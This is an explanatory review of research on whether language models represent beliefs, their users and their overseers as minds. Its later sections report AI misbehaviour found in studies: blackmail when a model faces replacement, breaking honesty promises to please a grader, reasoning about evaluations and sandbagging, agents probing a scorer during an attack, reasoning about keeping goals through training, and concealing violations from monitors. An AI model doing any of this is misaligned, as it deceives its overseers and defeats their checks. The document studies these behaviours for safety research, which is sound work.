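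The stories were designed to exclude shortcuts. They mentioned two colours and varied the order of the clauses, so the model couldn't rely on copying the only colour or repeating the last one. In some stories, the model had to infer a belief from what a character saw, as when Anna paints a cup blue, Ben repaints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it. Changing whom Carol had seen changed the answer 99% of the time, but made almost no difference when the text stated her belief outright. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no mistakes on such stories.

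Beliefs and facts are harder to keep apart when the fact comes from the model's training and not from the prompt. *Mechanist* (2026) gives the example of James, who believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles when it is in New Jersey. A model may answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the match is, or "New Jersey" when asked where James believes it is. GPT, Gemini and Claude models made such mistakes, as did several open model families, so even strong models can retrieve a fact when asked for a belief, or the reverse.

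### Beliefs and out-of-date timetables

The closest test to comparing Noor with her label adapts the false-photograph control that Saxe and Kanwisher used with brain scans. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) ran it on 20 language models in *On Emergent Social World Models*. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out running, and the model predicts where he will look first. In a control story, a transit agency changes the time of a bus after printing the timetable, and the model works out the departure time shown on the printed version. An outdated timetable, like an outdated signpost, matches a false belief more closely than a photograph does.

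The researchers recorded every unit in the model, meaning each number in each layer's output, just before the model had to answer. They picked the units whose activity differed most between stories about mental states and control stories, up to 1% of the total. They then set those units to zero and tested the model on existing benchmarks. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of units with the smallest differences. The stories about mental states covered false beliefs, communication, economic games and moral decisions, and gave the researchers eight ways of choosing the units.

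Removing the chosen units lowered theory-of-mind scores by an average of 0.25 across models and methods, on the scale of the researchers' regression (95% interval 0.14 to 0.35). This was 0.06 more than the drop from removing control units (0.02 to 0.11). If the scale is log odds, as is usual for such a regression, a model that started at 70% would lose about five percentage points, only a little over one of which would be due to choosing these units rather than the control units. Scores on tests of irony, indirect requests and other implied meanings fell about as much as theory-of-mind scores. The extra drop relative to the control came mainly from the stories about beliefs and economic games.

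In 13 of the models, Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested entity tracking, a task that involves no beliefs. The model reads a list of what several boxes contain and then has to say what is in one of them. Removing the chosen units damaged entity tracking much as it damaged theory of mind, and for most ways of choosing the units, it damaged entity tracking most. The damage to analogies was less consistent.

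Removing the units also affected the model's answers about the boxes, which would not be expected if the units worked only on minds. They more likely help the model match contents to the right name, which it has to do for the boxes, Tom's keys and the timetable. Prakash and colleagues' tags do the same job. The results therefore support a shared mechanism over a separate one for agents. Evidence for a separate mechanism would require a removal that impaired predictions about Tom but not answers about the boxes.

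The timetable stories may not have screened out units that track changes, even though they too involve an old and a new state. Half of the eight ways of choosing units did not use these stories, and the basic method pooled them with simpler controls, such as a description of how penguins swim or an explanation of why a bottle burst in the freezer. A unit that tracks changes could stand out against the simpler controls. A stricter method kept only units that responded differently to mental-state stories than to each kind of control. For the belief stories, about half of the units chosen by the basic and stricter methods were the same, and the damage from removing the units did not differ reliably between the two methods.

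Tsvilodub and colleagues caution that zeroing a whole group of units gives only a coarse picture, and that other ways of disabling them might give different results. The benchmarks may not measure the abilities their names suggest, and models might pass them with general intelligence or simple heuristics as well as with social reasoning. The researchers also find it puzzling that removing the units chosen with stories about communication did not have the effect they predicted. GPT-5 wrote the stories, and nobody has tested them on people in a brain scanner, so the results don't show that the models are organised like brains.

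The researchers also haven't made the direct comparison, because they used the timetable stories to choose the units, not to measure the effect of removing them. They could match the questions about Tom's keys and the timetable for difficulty, remove the units, and then test the model on both. If both scores fell equally, that would suggest the model uses the same machinery for beliefs and outdated records. If the model failed on Tom's beliefs but still answered correctly about the old timetable, that would be the best evidence so far for machinery that deals with minds.

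### How far the causal evidence answers the objection

The interventions rule out the simplest form of the word-statistics objection. After receiving activations from a story about tea, the model answers "beer", as the lookback account predicts and no association between words would. Prakash and colleagues drew their stories from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 contents, so memory of particular combinations can't explain the results either. The model learned its procedure from text, but the procedure works across different characters, objects and contents.

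This reply covers only the short, fixed-pattern stories that the researchers tested. The lookback experiments also used only stories on which the model had answered correctly. A model could use lookups in those stories and a shallow pattern elsewhere. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about as many of 40 new false-belief tasks as six-year-old children do. But Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to such tasks can easily make language models fail. In a standard task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and forms a false belief about what is inside. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, models often still predicted the false belief.

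A model that fails in these ways may still be able to represent beliefs, because even a working lookup gives the wrong answer if the model has the wrong facts about what a character saw. *Understanding Large Language Models* also describes an analysis that traced many such failures to weak world models, which would include failing to infer that people can see through a transparent bag. Rivière and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since OLMo generally learned to report facts about a scene, such as where the object was, before it succeeded with false beliefs. GPT-4o's tendency to call informed characters mistaken could also come from ignoring the open door.

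The causal evidence also doesn't show that a model combines a character's beliefs with their goals to predict what they will do. Noor's belief and the label can both be out of date, but only her belief combines with a goal to produce an action. Steele and colleagues' models only named colours, which the researchers note doesn't test predictions of action. Zhu and colleagues came closer by improving Mistral's predictions of what mistaken characters would do, but its score of 40% was still poor.

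A better test would change Noor's encoded belief from oat to almond and ask what she does next. The model should predict that she will pour the milk away and start again if the customer wanted oat, but carry on if the customer wanted almond. Changing the encoded label should affect the forecast only if Noor reads the label. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest altering a model's representations of beliefs while it plays a game that requires theory of mind but includes no questions about it. They knew of nobody who had tried this.

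## Testing how language models separate self, user and others

The model plays no part in the stories about Noor and Tom, but in a chat it writes one side of the conversation. It therefore needs a self-other distinction, keeping its own words, states and goals apart from someone else's. Developers train chat models to write as a character usually called the Assistant, so "self" here means the Assistant's side of the conversation, whether or not the model is conscious.

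### Whose emotion, on whose turn

Emotions make a convenient test because two speakers can feel differently about the same event. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations across the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They call the resulting direction in the activations an emotion vector.

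To separate the speakers, they then generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with a random emotion for each. They looked for emotion directions in four cases:

| | On the user's turn | On the Assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| The user's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| The Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

Sofroniew and colleagues found that a language model had separate directions for the present speaker's anger and the other speaker's anger, rather than for the user's and the Assistant's. The direction for the user's anger on the user's turn closely matched the one for the Assistant's anger on the Assistant's turn. The two directions for the other speaker's anger, one from each turn, also matched. The present-speaker and other-speaker directions were nearly at right angles, which in a space with thousands of dimensions makes them about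 as unrelated as two directions picked at random. So when an angry user complains to a calm Assistant, the model represents the user's anger along one direction on the user's turn and a different one on the Assistant's turn.

The researchers found very similar directions when they renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model therefore seems to reuse the same two sets of directions for any pair of speakers, with neither set specific to the user or the Assistant.

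The two sets may not represent speakers as such. A speaker's emotion usually shows in the words of the current turn, while the other speaker's has to come from earlier text. The model might just be separating the emotion that matters for the next few words from emotions in earlier text. One could test this by having a calm Assistant read out the user's angry letter. If the present-speaker direction for anger became active, it would be tracking the emotion in the text rather than the speaker's.

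Another of the team's experiments points towards this simpler explanation. They wrote 16 passages in which two people feel different emotions, each followed by a sentence that mentions both people again. At the second mention of a calm friend, the vector for "calm" was weak in the early layers and rose in later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model had evidently linked each emotion to the right person and recalled it when that person came up. These vectors resemble the present-speaker directions, but here they were active for someone who wasn't speaking.

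This kind of recall may not be specific to people either. After "the soup is hot but the tea is cold", a later mention of the soup would probably bring back "hot". The study doesn't compare people with objects, so it shows that the model distinguishes one person from another but doesn't establish whether it distinguishes people from objects.

### The search for a lasting state

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the model keeps representing a speaker's emotion when the current words have nothing to do with it, much as a person who gets bad news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. They generated dialogues in which a character expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something else. They then trained a probe to identify the emotion from 15 options, where guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

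| What the character was doing | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expressing the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hiding it | 76.0% |
| Discussing a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writing a story | 76.0% |
| Discussing other people | 82.6% |

Despite these scores, the probe failed on ordinary documents. It was barely active on them, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. They don't rule out a lasting state in a form that a linear probe can't read. A transformer may not need one, since its attention heads can retrieve an emotion from earlier in the text whenever it becomes relevant.

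The same vectors also affect how the model acts as the Assistant. In one test scenario, an AI email assistant learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. The researchers had derived these vectors from stories about other characters, so the model uses at least some of the same representations for those characters and for its own role.

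### Marking the model's own messages

The emotion directions don't single out the Assistant, but other parts of a model might. A chat model receives the whole conversation as one text, in which a template marks each message as coming from the user, the Assistant or the system (the developer's instructions). In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They placed the same neutral text in all three kinds of message and compared each model's activations across them.

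Write D for the distance between the activations for two versions of a text, with A for Assistant, U for user and S for system. The researchers computed

R = D(U, S) / ½[D(A, U) + D(A, S)].

Suppose the user and system versions are 1 unit apart and the Assistant version is 4 units from both. Then R is 0.25, so the Assistant version stands out. Singling out the user version instead gives 4/2.5, or 1.6. A layer passed if the Assistant's ratio was the smallest of the three for at least 80% of the texts held back for testing. A model counted as marking its own messages if any layer after the first third passed, and 13 of the 25 models met this standard.

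The researchers also asked each model who had written the message. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you", meaning the AI assistant, with a probability of 0.77 for Assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the others. Seven models recognised their own messages, and all seven were among the 13 that marked them. If marking and recognition were unrelated, the probability of this would be 0.004. This calculation treats the models as independent, but the seven include two pairs in which both models come from the same developer.

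Causal interventions give better evidence of a link. At each layer, Li and colleagues found the eight directions along which a text changed most between its Assistant and user versions. They then replaced the Assistant version's values along those directions with the user version's. In all six models they edited, one of them in two modes, the rate of "you" fell to 0.07 or less. The reverse edit made the models claim some of the user's messages, though in the weakest case it closed only 9% of the gap. Editing random directions changed the rate by at most 0.15. That is close to the first edit's smallest effect, 0.17, but in Qwen3.8-27B the first edit's effect was several times larger. The edited models could still repeat the last number in the message and multiply two other numbers, so the edits hadn't simply damaged them.

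Another test used a number-guessing game instead of asking the model who had written a message. In the game, one player thinks of a number and the other guesses it. The writer of a message announced that they were the one thinking of the number. The model should have told the user to go ahead if the message was its own, and guessed if the message was the user's. Where a model could play the game reliably, the edits changed its role only in the predicted direction, and random edits changed it in at most 2% of games.

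The mark can depend on a small formatting detail. Qwen3.8-27B's template adds an empty reasoning block to earlier Assistant messages. When the researchers left the block out and ran the model without reasoning, its probability of attributing its own messages to itself fell from 0.79 to 0.10, and the mark remained in only 9 of 64 layers. With reasoning switched on, the model still attributed 63% of them to itself. Two other models, phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B, have the mark without any such formatting, so a formatting cue can't explain every case.

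Training seems to matter more than architecture or general ability. Two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B lack the mark, and recognition was unrelated to scores on a difficult science test. Li and colleagues suspect that the mark comes from training models to act as agents, which have to keep their own records separate from everything else they read. They haven't tested this by comparing versions of a model before and after such training.

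Even a robust mark would only separate the Assistant's messages from the rest. It might not separate people from things, because a person writes the user's messages and usually the system message. A fourth version could present the text as the output of a tool such as a thermometer. If the user version were as distinct from the tool version as the Assistant version is, that would suggest the model distinguishes sources that are agents from those that aren't.

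### Recognising its own style

Li and colleagues' texts counted as the model's "own" only because the template labelled them that way. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested whether a model can recognise text it really wrote, without a label. The study gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one-sentence summaries of news articles and asked whether it had written them. The model identified its own summaries as its own with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88, and almost never did so for summaries written by people.

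The same network then wrote summaries while playing 22 other characters. As the Assistant, it claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 but the pirate's with only 0.05. It had written both. What it recognises is therefore text that the Assistant might have written, and not text that this particular network produced. (By the same token, it can't tell its own words from those of an identical copy.)

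G. also had each character judge the others' summaries. The pirate claimed the dragon's with a probability of 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with only 0.30. For characters far from the Assistant in style, the best guide to these judgments was

H(Assistant) − H(character),

where H is how uncertain the model is about each next word while reading the text in that role. A pirate tends to claim a text if it is easier to predict as a pirate than as the Assistant. G. tried replacing the Assistant in this formula with each of the 22 characters, and none worked as well across the distinctive characters. The evidence consists of correlations, so it doesn't show that the model carries out this comparison. But it does suggest that the Assistant has a special place in judgments of authorship, which it doesn't seem to have in Claude's emotion directions.

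### Claims about having a mind

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, tested whether models that readily attribute minds to themselves are better at reasoning about other minds. They used three small models, the largest with nine billion parameters. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and often to avoid claiming to be conscious. Kim and colleagues found the direction in the activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and removed it, which stops the models from refusing.

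The models then rated themselves higher on agency (by 2.87 points), having a soul (2.37), consciousness (2.10), sentience (1.82) and personhood (1.16). But their scores on three theory-of-mind tests showed no statistically significant change (+2.4, −4.2 and +0.8 percentage points). The 4.2-point drop had a p-value of 0.063, so a modest loss on that test remains possible.

Removing the direction seems to have made the models readier to attribute a mind to almost anything, not just to themselves. On a scale from 0 to 10, their ratings of minds rose by 2.28 points for chatbots, 2.13 for technology such as robots, 2.32 for natural things such as the ocean, 1.62 for animals and only 0.74 for people.

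A model can thus say that the ocean has a mind without getting any better or worse at predicting what people will do. Conversely, S.M. could think about agents but described the triangles as mere shapes. Asking a model which things have minds is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it predicts them as agents.

### What a user's wording gives away

In a 2024 study, Chen and colleagues trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes were 94–98% accurate, which many readers took as evidence that the model forms an internal representation of its user.

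As a baseline for these probes, Garg trained a classifier on short sequences from the text of the conversations, without the model's activations. It was 92–98% accurate. The published probes for reading attributes all scored within the baseline's margin of error, and a baseline this high leaves almost no room for a probe to provide evidence that the model had inferred anything. The wording alone is enough to identify the attribute because a language model played the users and wrote the conversations to reveal it. The classifier was just as accurate when it was given only the user's turns.

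This means the probe scores aren't evidence that the network models the user, but it doesn't rule out such a model, because a network can compute a user's age even when the words make it obvious. Garg also found that the classifier's score, the floor that probes must beat, fell to 76–90% when it was trained on conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested on those from Llama-2-Chat. Testing probes across sets of conversations would therefore give them more room to exceed the floor.

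The re-analysis also does not settle the causal part of Chen and colleagues' work. Sofroniew and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues could change the model's behaviour by altering its representations of these attributes. This shows that the representations affect the output, but they might not be specifically about the user. Pushing the activations towards "elderly" might make the model write about old age in general. One could test this with a prompt in which a young user asks about a present for a grandmother. If the representation is specific to the user, changing the encoded age should affect how the model addresses the user, but not what it assumes about the grandmother.

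### Writing a new belief about the user

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate what a model believes about its user, whether or not the belief is true. They studied three models of seven or eight billion parameters and 13 user attributes, including gender, income, emotional state and intent.

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest way to spend a week in Rome. When the researchers ask the model about the user's income, it might give "low" a probability of 70%, "middle" 25% and "high" 5%. The method, Belief Self-Distillation, uses this answer as its target and then works in three steps:

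1. One copy of the model reads the conversation. A learned matrix A compresses its activations h at one layer, about 4,000 numbers, into a vector v of 128 numbers, so that v = Ah.
2. A second copy sees only the question about income. Another learned matrix, B, adds the vector to its activations h′, which become h′ + Bv.
3. Training adjusts A and B, but not the model, until the second copy also answers roughly 70%, 25% and 5%.

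The second copy isn't given the conversation, so v is its only source of information about this user. The researchers trained the two matrices on about 50,000 conversations, a mixture of ordinary chats and attempts to get harmful answers from a model.

To change a belief about gender, they took the average v for users the model believed to be female, subtracted the average for those it believed to be male, and added the difference to the activations through B. In Llama-3.1-8B, such edits changed 78% of answers about the target attribute. Edits of the same size made directly from the raw activations changed 21%, and random ones changed 13%. The advantage was smaller in the other two models. The edits also changed 37% of Llama's answers about attributes they weren't meant to affect.

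Holmov and colleagues also trained probes on messages in which users stated their attributes. These probes had F1 scores, averaged over the possible answers, of at least 0.98 on similar messages but only 0.39–0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 there. Part of the gap arises because the test on natural conversations was scored against the model's beliefs about the user, and only the second kind of probe had been trained on such beliefs. Even so, the result is a reason not to study user models only with users who state their attributes.

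Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of a set of harmful requests. When the researchers shifted its representation of the user's intent from adversarial to benign, it refused 62% of the same requests. Random changes of the same size had a much weaker effect, as did changing its representation of the user's gender.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that refusal depends partly on how the model represents the user. This is plausible, but the direction they edited may not represent intent alone. In all three models, it was almost the same as the directions for a hostile manner, distrust of AI and a low tolerance for errors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. Sceptical users needn't have bad intentions, so a model that represented intent accurately should distinguish more clearly between scepticism and bad intent. Suspicious users in the training data also tended to make harmful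 requests, so the edit might have made the model represent the request itself as less harmful.

A prompt in which a content moderator asks for help classifying someone else's abusive message would test whether the direction represents the user's intent or the prompt's content. The moderator has a good purpose, but the message is harmful. If the direction represents the user's intent, it should read "benign" for the moderator and "adversarial" for the person who wrote the message. If it reads "adversarial" for both, it is probably tracking the content.

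### When the user is wrong

The previous section described models that keep a character's false belief apart from the facts. They do this less well when the false belief is the user's. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, gave 15 models statements such as "I believe that bats are blind" and asked whether the speaker believes this. The correct answer is yes, even though bats can see. In the third-person version, the belief is Mary's. When the belief was false, the models answered correctly 80.7% of the time on average for a third person and 54.4% for the user.

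The researchers later extended the study to 24 models and about 13,000 questions. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that the newer models in that study scored 95% on questions about a third person's false belief but only 62.6% when the false belief was the user's. The third-person score shows that these models can represent and report a false belief, so the difficulty arises when the user is the one who holds it.

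This is probably because developers train the Assistant to correct its users. A user who says that bats are blind normally needs to hear that they aren't, but nobody expects the Assistant to correct Mary, who isn't in the conversation. If this explanation is right, the model may well represent the user's belief but answer whether bats are blind instead of whether the user believes it. A probe could help test this. If it could read "the user believes that bats are blind" from the activations just before the model answered "no", the error would be in how the model chose its answer, not in how it represented the user.

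These results also come from older models. The 24 tested included GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*. More recent models are better at tracking other people's beliefs. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports scores that give credit only if a model gets every version of a question right. GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023. Four recent models, including Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored above 60. One of them, GPT-5.5, scored 67.4, while people scored 87.5. But those questions are about what third parties believe, so they don't show whether the gap between Mary and the user has closed.

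A test of the gap in current models should ask for a prediction as well as a report. Suppose a user writes, "I think the chemist is still in Mill Lane, and I'm about to walk there", and the model has a notice that the shop has moved to Station Road. If asked where the user will go first, the model should answer Mill Lane, and it can add that the shop has moved. Asking the same question about Mary would show whether the model predicts both people equally well. If Mary has left a note of the old address on the fridge, asking which address is on it would also test the model on an equally outdated inert record.

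## Judging whether a model treats its overseer as an agent

Besides users, a language model deals with overseers, the people or systems that train, test, grade or monitor it. An overseer can be a person who reads the model's work, another language model, or a short script that compares an answer with a stored one. A model might represent the person, who is an agent, differently from the script, which is inert, or it might treat every overseer as a set of rules to satisfy.

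Suppose a model has to repair a program that calculates hotel bills. Six automatic tests check the program, and an engineer called Priya reads the model's report. The repaired program passes all six tests but gives the wrong bill for any stay that includes 29 February, a case none of the tests covers.

A model that treats its overseer as a fixed check chooses its output only by whether it will pass. This repair passes, so the model submits it. If the repair had failed one test, the model might have made the program return the expected bill for that one stay. The model could cheat this way without representing what Priya believes, as long as it represented what the test compares.

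A model that treats its overseer, Priya, as an agent represents what she knows, what she wants and what she will conclude. She wants correct bills, doesn't know about the leap-day error, and will think the program is ready if she reads only that all tests pass. An honest model can use that forecast to decide what to tell her, while a deceptive one can use it to decide what to leave out. Whether a model is honest or cheats on tests is therefore poor evidence of whether it represents its overseer as an agent.

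### Varying what the overseer knows

Animals raise the same problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog has given its owner a false belief, but it may have learned only that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it whines just as much, it is probably repeating a habit. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what the opponent believes, and would stop if the opponent had seen the cards.

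An experimenter could do the same with the hotel program by holding the tests and the scoring fixed and changing only what Priya knows. In one version, the project's files show that she has read a customer's complaint about a leap-day bill, and in the other she hasn't. The experimenter then counts how often the model's report mentions the error.

| How the model treats Priya | When she doesn't know about the error | When she already knows |
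|---|---|---|
| As part of a fixed check | Mentions it equally often | Mentions it equally often |
| As an agent it wants to inform | Mentions it more often | Mentions it less often |
| As an agent it wants to mislead | Mentions it less often | Mentions it more often |

The complaint also adds words about leap days to the prompt, which alone could make the model mention the error. A control version would have the complaint read by Omar, a colleague who will never see the report, instead of Priya. If Omar's knowledge changes the report as much as Priya's does, the model is reacting to the complaint's text regardless of who reads it. Another control would replace Priya with a script that compares the report with a list of known errors. If the model adjusts to gaps in the list just as it adjusts to gaps in Priya's knowledge, it may be tracking what information is available for the check without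 treating her as a mind.

A thorough model might report every error regardless of what Priya knows, so its reports would look like those of a model that ignores her. The experimenter therefore also needs to examine the activations. A probe trained on other projects should predict from them whether Priya knows about a given error, and should do so more accurately than a baseline that uses the wording of the files. Changing the activations to encode "doesn't know" instead of "knows" should make the model explain the error more fully, even if it would have mentioned the error anyway.

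### What the grader rewards

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, but they changed models' beliefs about what the grader rewards rather than about what it knows. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these two preferences. The researchers didn't state the grader's preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test and choose whatever they think the evaluator wants.

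The documents had to describe a grader whose preference conflicted with another party's. In early trials that described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that the others shared it, so a model that followed the grader's preference might have been trying to please its users.

Højmark and colleagues used two checkpoints, or saved copies, of OpenAI's o3 model, both taken during training but before any safety training. Both copies faced the same coding task, which they could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. The last column gives the odds of a broken promise in the first condition divided by the odds in the second.

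| Checkpoint | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing therefore changed its behavior little, as one would expect if the model already represented the grader this way.

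The same trend appeared with choices that have no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader over users or company leaders as training went on, while its preferences among the other parties changed much less. The researchers also tested the method on three models, each trained to please the grader, users or company leaders. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

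The two copies received identical tasks, so the task text can't explain the difference between them. The late checkpoint was using a belief about its grader. But the documents described an automated grader, and a script can reward finished tasks just as a person can, so the results fit a model that represents the grader as a procedure with a scoring rule. The same method could test whether the model also represents what the grader has seen, if both sets of documents described the same scoring rule but disagreed on that point.

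### Reasoning about scorers and training

In July 2026, about 700 of the agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

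The agents believed that a language model would read their transcripts and judge how they had reached their answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents had inferred it from a paper about the benchmark, so they were acting on their own inference about the scorer rather than on a habit learned from being scored by it.

The evidence favours reading that picture as a detailed model of a procedure rather than of a mind. The picture included what the scorer would read and conclude, but a rule that rejects any answer reached in the wrong way would lead to the same expectations. Finding out how something is implemented is also what one does with a mechanism. However, this evidence is an interpretation of more than a thousand very long transcripts, and METR had to delegate much of that work to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

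Some models also reason about the training process itself. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report that this language model occasionally considers that training could reinforce its current actions and make similar ones more likely in future models. It did so unprompted, in tasks that mentioned neither training nor future models. In the paper's examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to think its developers wanted the goals it was protecting. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep those goals by behaving well in training.

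Training follows a mathematical rule, which has no beliefs, so a model that predicts the effects of training is predicting an inert process. It can do this without considering what any developer knows. GLM-5.3 would be treating its developers as agents if it reasoned that they had misunderstood something and would therefore choose the wrong training. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit of predicting training's effects grew out of reasoning about graders and rewards during reinforcement learning.

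*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports that "metagaming" became more common while o3 was in training. The term means reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of a task. In one test, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would block it. Reasoning about being evaluated increased over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose.

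Both versions contained nearly the same announcement of an evaluation, so the difference can't come from the model recognising the style of a test. The model seems to have reasoned about oversight when it had something to gain from doing so. However, the rule about the threshold is again a procedure.

Other details suggest that the model has a less precise idea of who its overseers are. It used "evaluation" and "training" somewhat interchangeably. It also used "Redwood", apparently from the name of a safety research organisation, for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing, and across five tests it used that word more often than "OpenAI". A model that represented a particular overseer with its own knowledge and aims should distinguish such names, so this looks more like recognition of a familiar kind of text.

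### Signs inside the network

A model can register that it is being tested or graded without writing this down. Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the safety document accompanying their release, reports significant rates of test awareness and of reasoning about grading, some of it not put into words. A summary of the card by the company Digital Applied (2026) reports unspoken awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments whose graders were especially easy to exploit. It describes 6% of episodes as actively exploitative.

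Højmark and colleagues describe further results from Anthropic's cards. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the activations found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Fable 5, linear probes separated environments that were easy to exploit from harder ones, and the distinction grew during training. Pushing the activations away from the grader representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

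These signs need the same controls as any other probe. Tests tend to be tidier than ordinary requests, and coding exercises often include test files, so a classifier given only the text might detect "being tested" almost as well as a probe does. The experiment on Fable 5 gives better evidence because it suggests the network uses the information. Even so, being easy to exploit is a property of the check, so a probe could find it in a network that had never represented a grader as wanting or believing anything.

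Steering a model's activations can also change its behaviour for unrelated reasons. The news site gentic.news reports that a team from the UK's AI Security Institute examined Anthropic's methods using GLM-5, an open-weight model. The team thought Anthropic's experiments had probably revealed real gaming of evaluations. But it advised caution about safety claims based on steering, and called for more work on the effects of steering along directions with unrelated meanings.

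Even a direction that reliably affects behaviour may be mislabelled. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts*, argues that the emotion vectors Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview might instead track situations, such as running out of options or hiding a violation where someone may be watching. People describe such situations in emotional language, so the two would be hard to tell apart. Similarly, a direction that seems to represent an overseer could represent the situation of being graded, without representing any particular grader.

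The strongest hint in these readings that a model represents its overseer as having a mind comes from episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed something it had done. Anthropic examined these episodes using features, which are directions in the model's activations that a second network finds and researchers label by what activates them. Features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active. A script can't be suspicious, so a model that is trying to avoid suspicion seems to be predicting what somebody will believe. But a feature for avoiding suspicion might also become active whenever a text describes a cover-up, even in a novel.

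Peiris proposes applying the emotion probes to these same episodes. If the probes stayed flat while the concealment features were active, the emotion vectors would be missing what matters for the model's behaviour. This test would help distinguish representations of emotions from representations of situations, but it wouldn't show whether the model represents the overseer's mind separately from the situation. Testing that would require changing what the overseer knows while keeping the situation the same. If the feature for avoiding suspicion became less active once the model learned that Priya already knew everything, the feature would be tracking her beliefs.

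### Whether developers should want models to understand their overseers

The hotel program shows why developers might want a model to treat its overseer as an agent. A model that optimizes only for passing the tests has no reason to mention 29 February, and if a test expected a wrong bill, it would reproduce the mistake. A model that represents what Priya wants can point out the bad test, and one that represents what she knows can tell her what she has missed. Højmark and colleagues make a related argument about models that aim at reward. Without a grader, such a model has no reason to do what its developers intended, and with a flawed grader, it will prioritize making its work look right over getting it right.

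The counterargument is that the same knowledge lets a model deceive its overseers and makes tests less informative. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that a model that behaves well mainly because it thinks someone is monitoring it may behave badly wherever it thinks nobody is. Training against the bad behaviour might then only teach it more about what overseers reward. Most of this applies equally to a model that sees oversight as a procedure, since it needs to know only when a check is running and what the check covers. A model that represents overseers as agents can also exploit a particular person's mistakes.

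Developers could try to teach models what overseers want while withholding information about how oversight works. This might help with the details of monitoring systems, but the main difficulty would remain, because an honest model has to represent the fact that Priya hasn't noticed the error in order to warn her, and a deceptive model could use the same information to determine that it can stay silent. The experiments on characters' beliefs suggest that models trained on human writing will probably learn to represent such facts anyway.

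How a model uses the knowledge is easier to influence. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes knowing an action's consequences from giving them weight when acting. A model might be able to explain that Priya will send out wrong bills and still ignore this after hours of trying to make the tests pass.

The precautions developers need also depend on what the model wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a model that wants only a high reward in its current task would probably be noticeable at first, but that a model could instead want to be deployed, regardless of reward. Such a model would have more reason to care what its developers conclude about it, and a rich representation of them would make it more dangerous. The same representation would be useful in a model that wants its developers to be well informed. Developers therefore have good reason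 to run the test with Priya before deployment, and to worry about any model that tells her less when she knows less.

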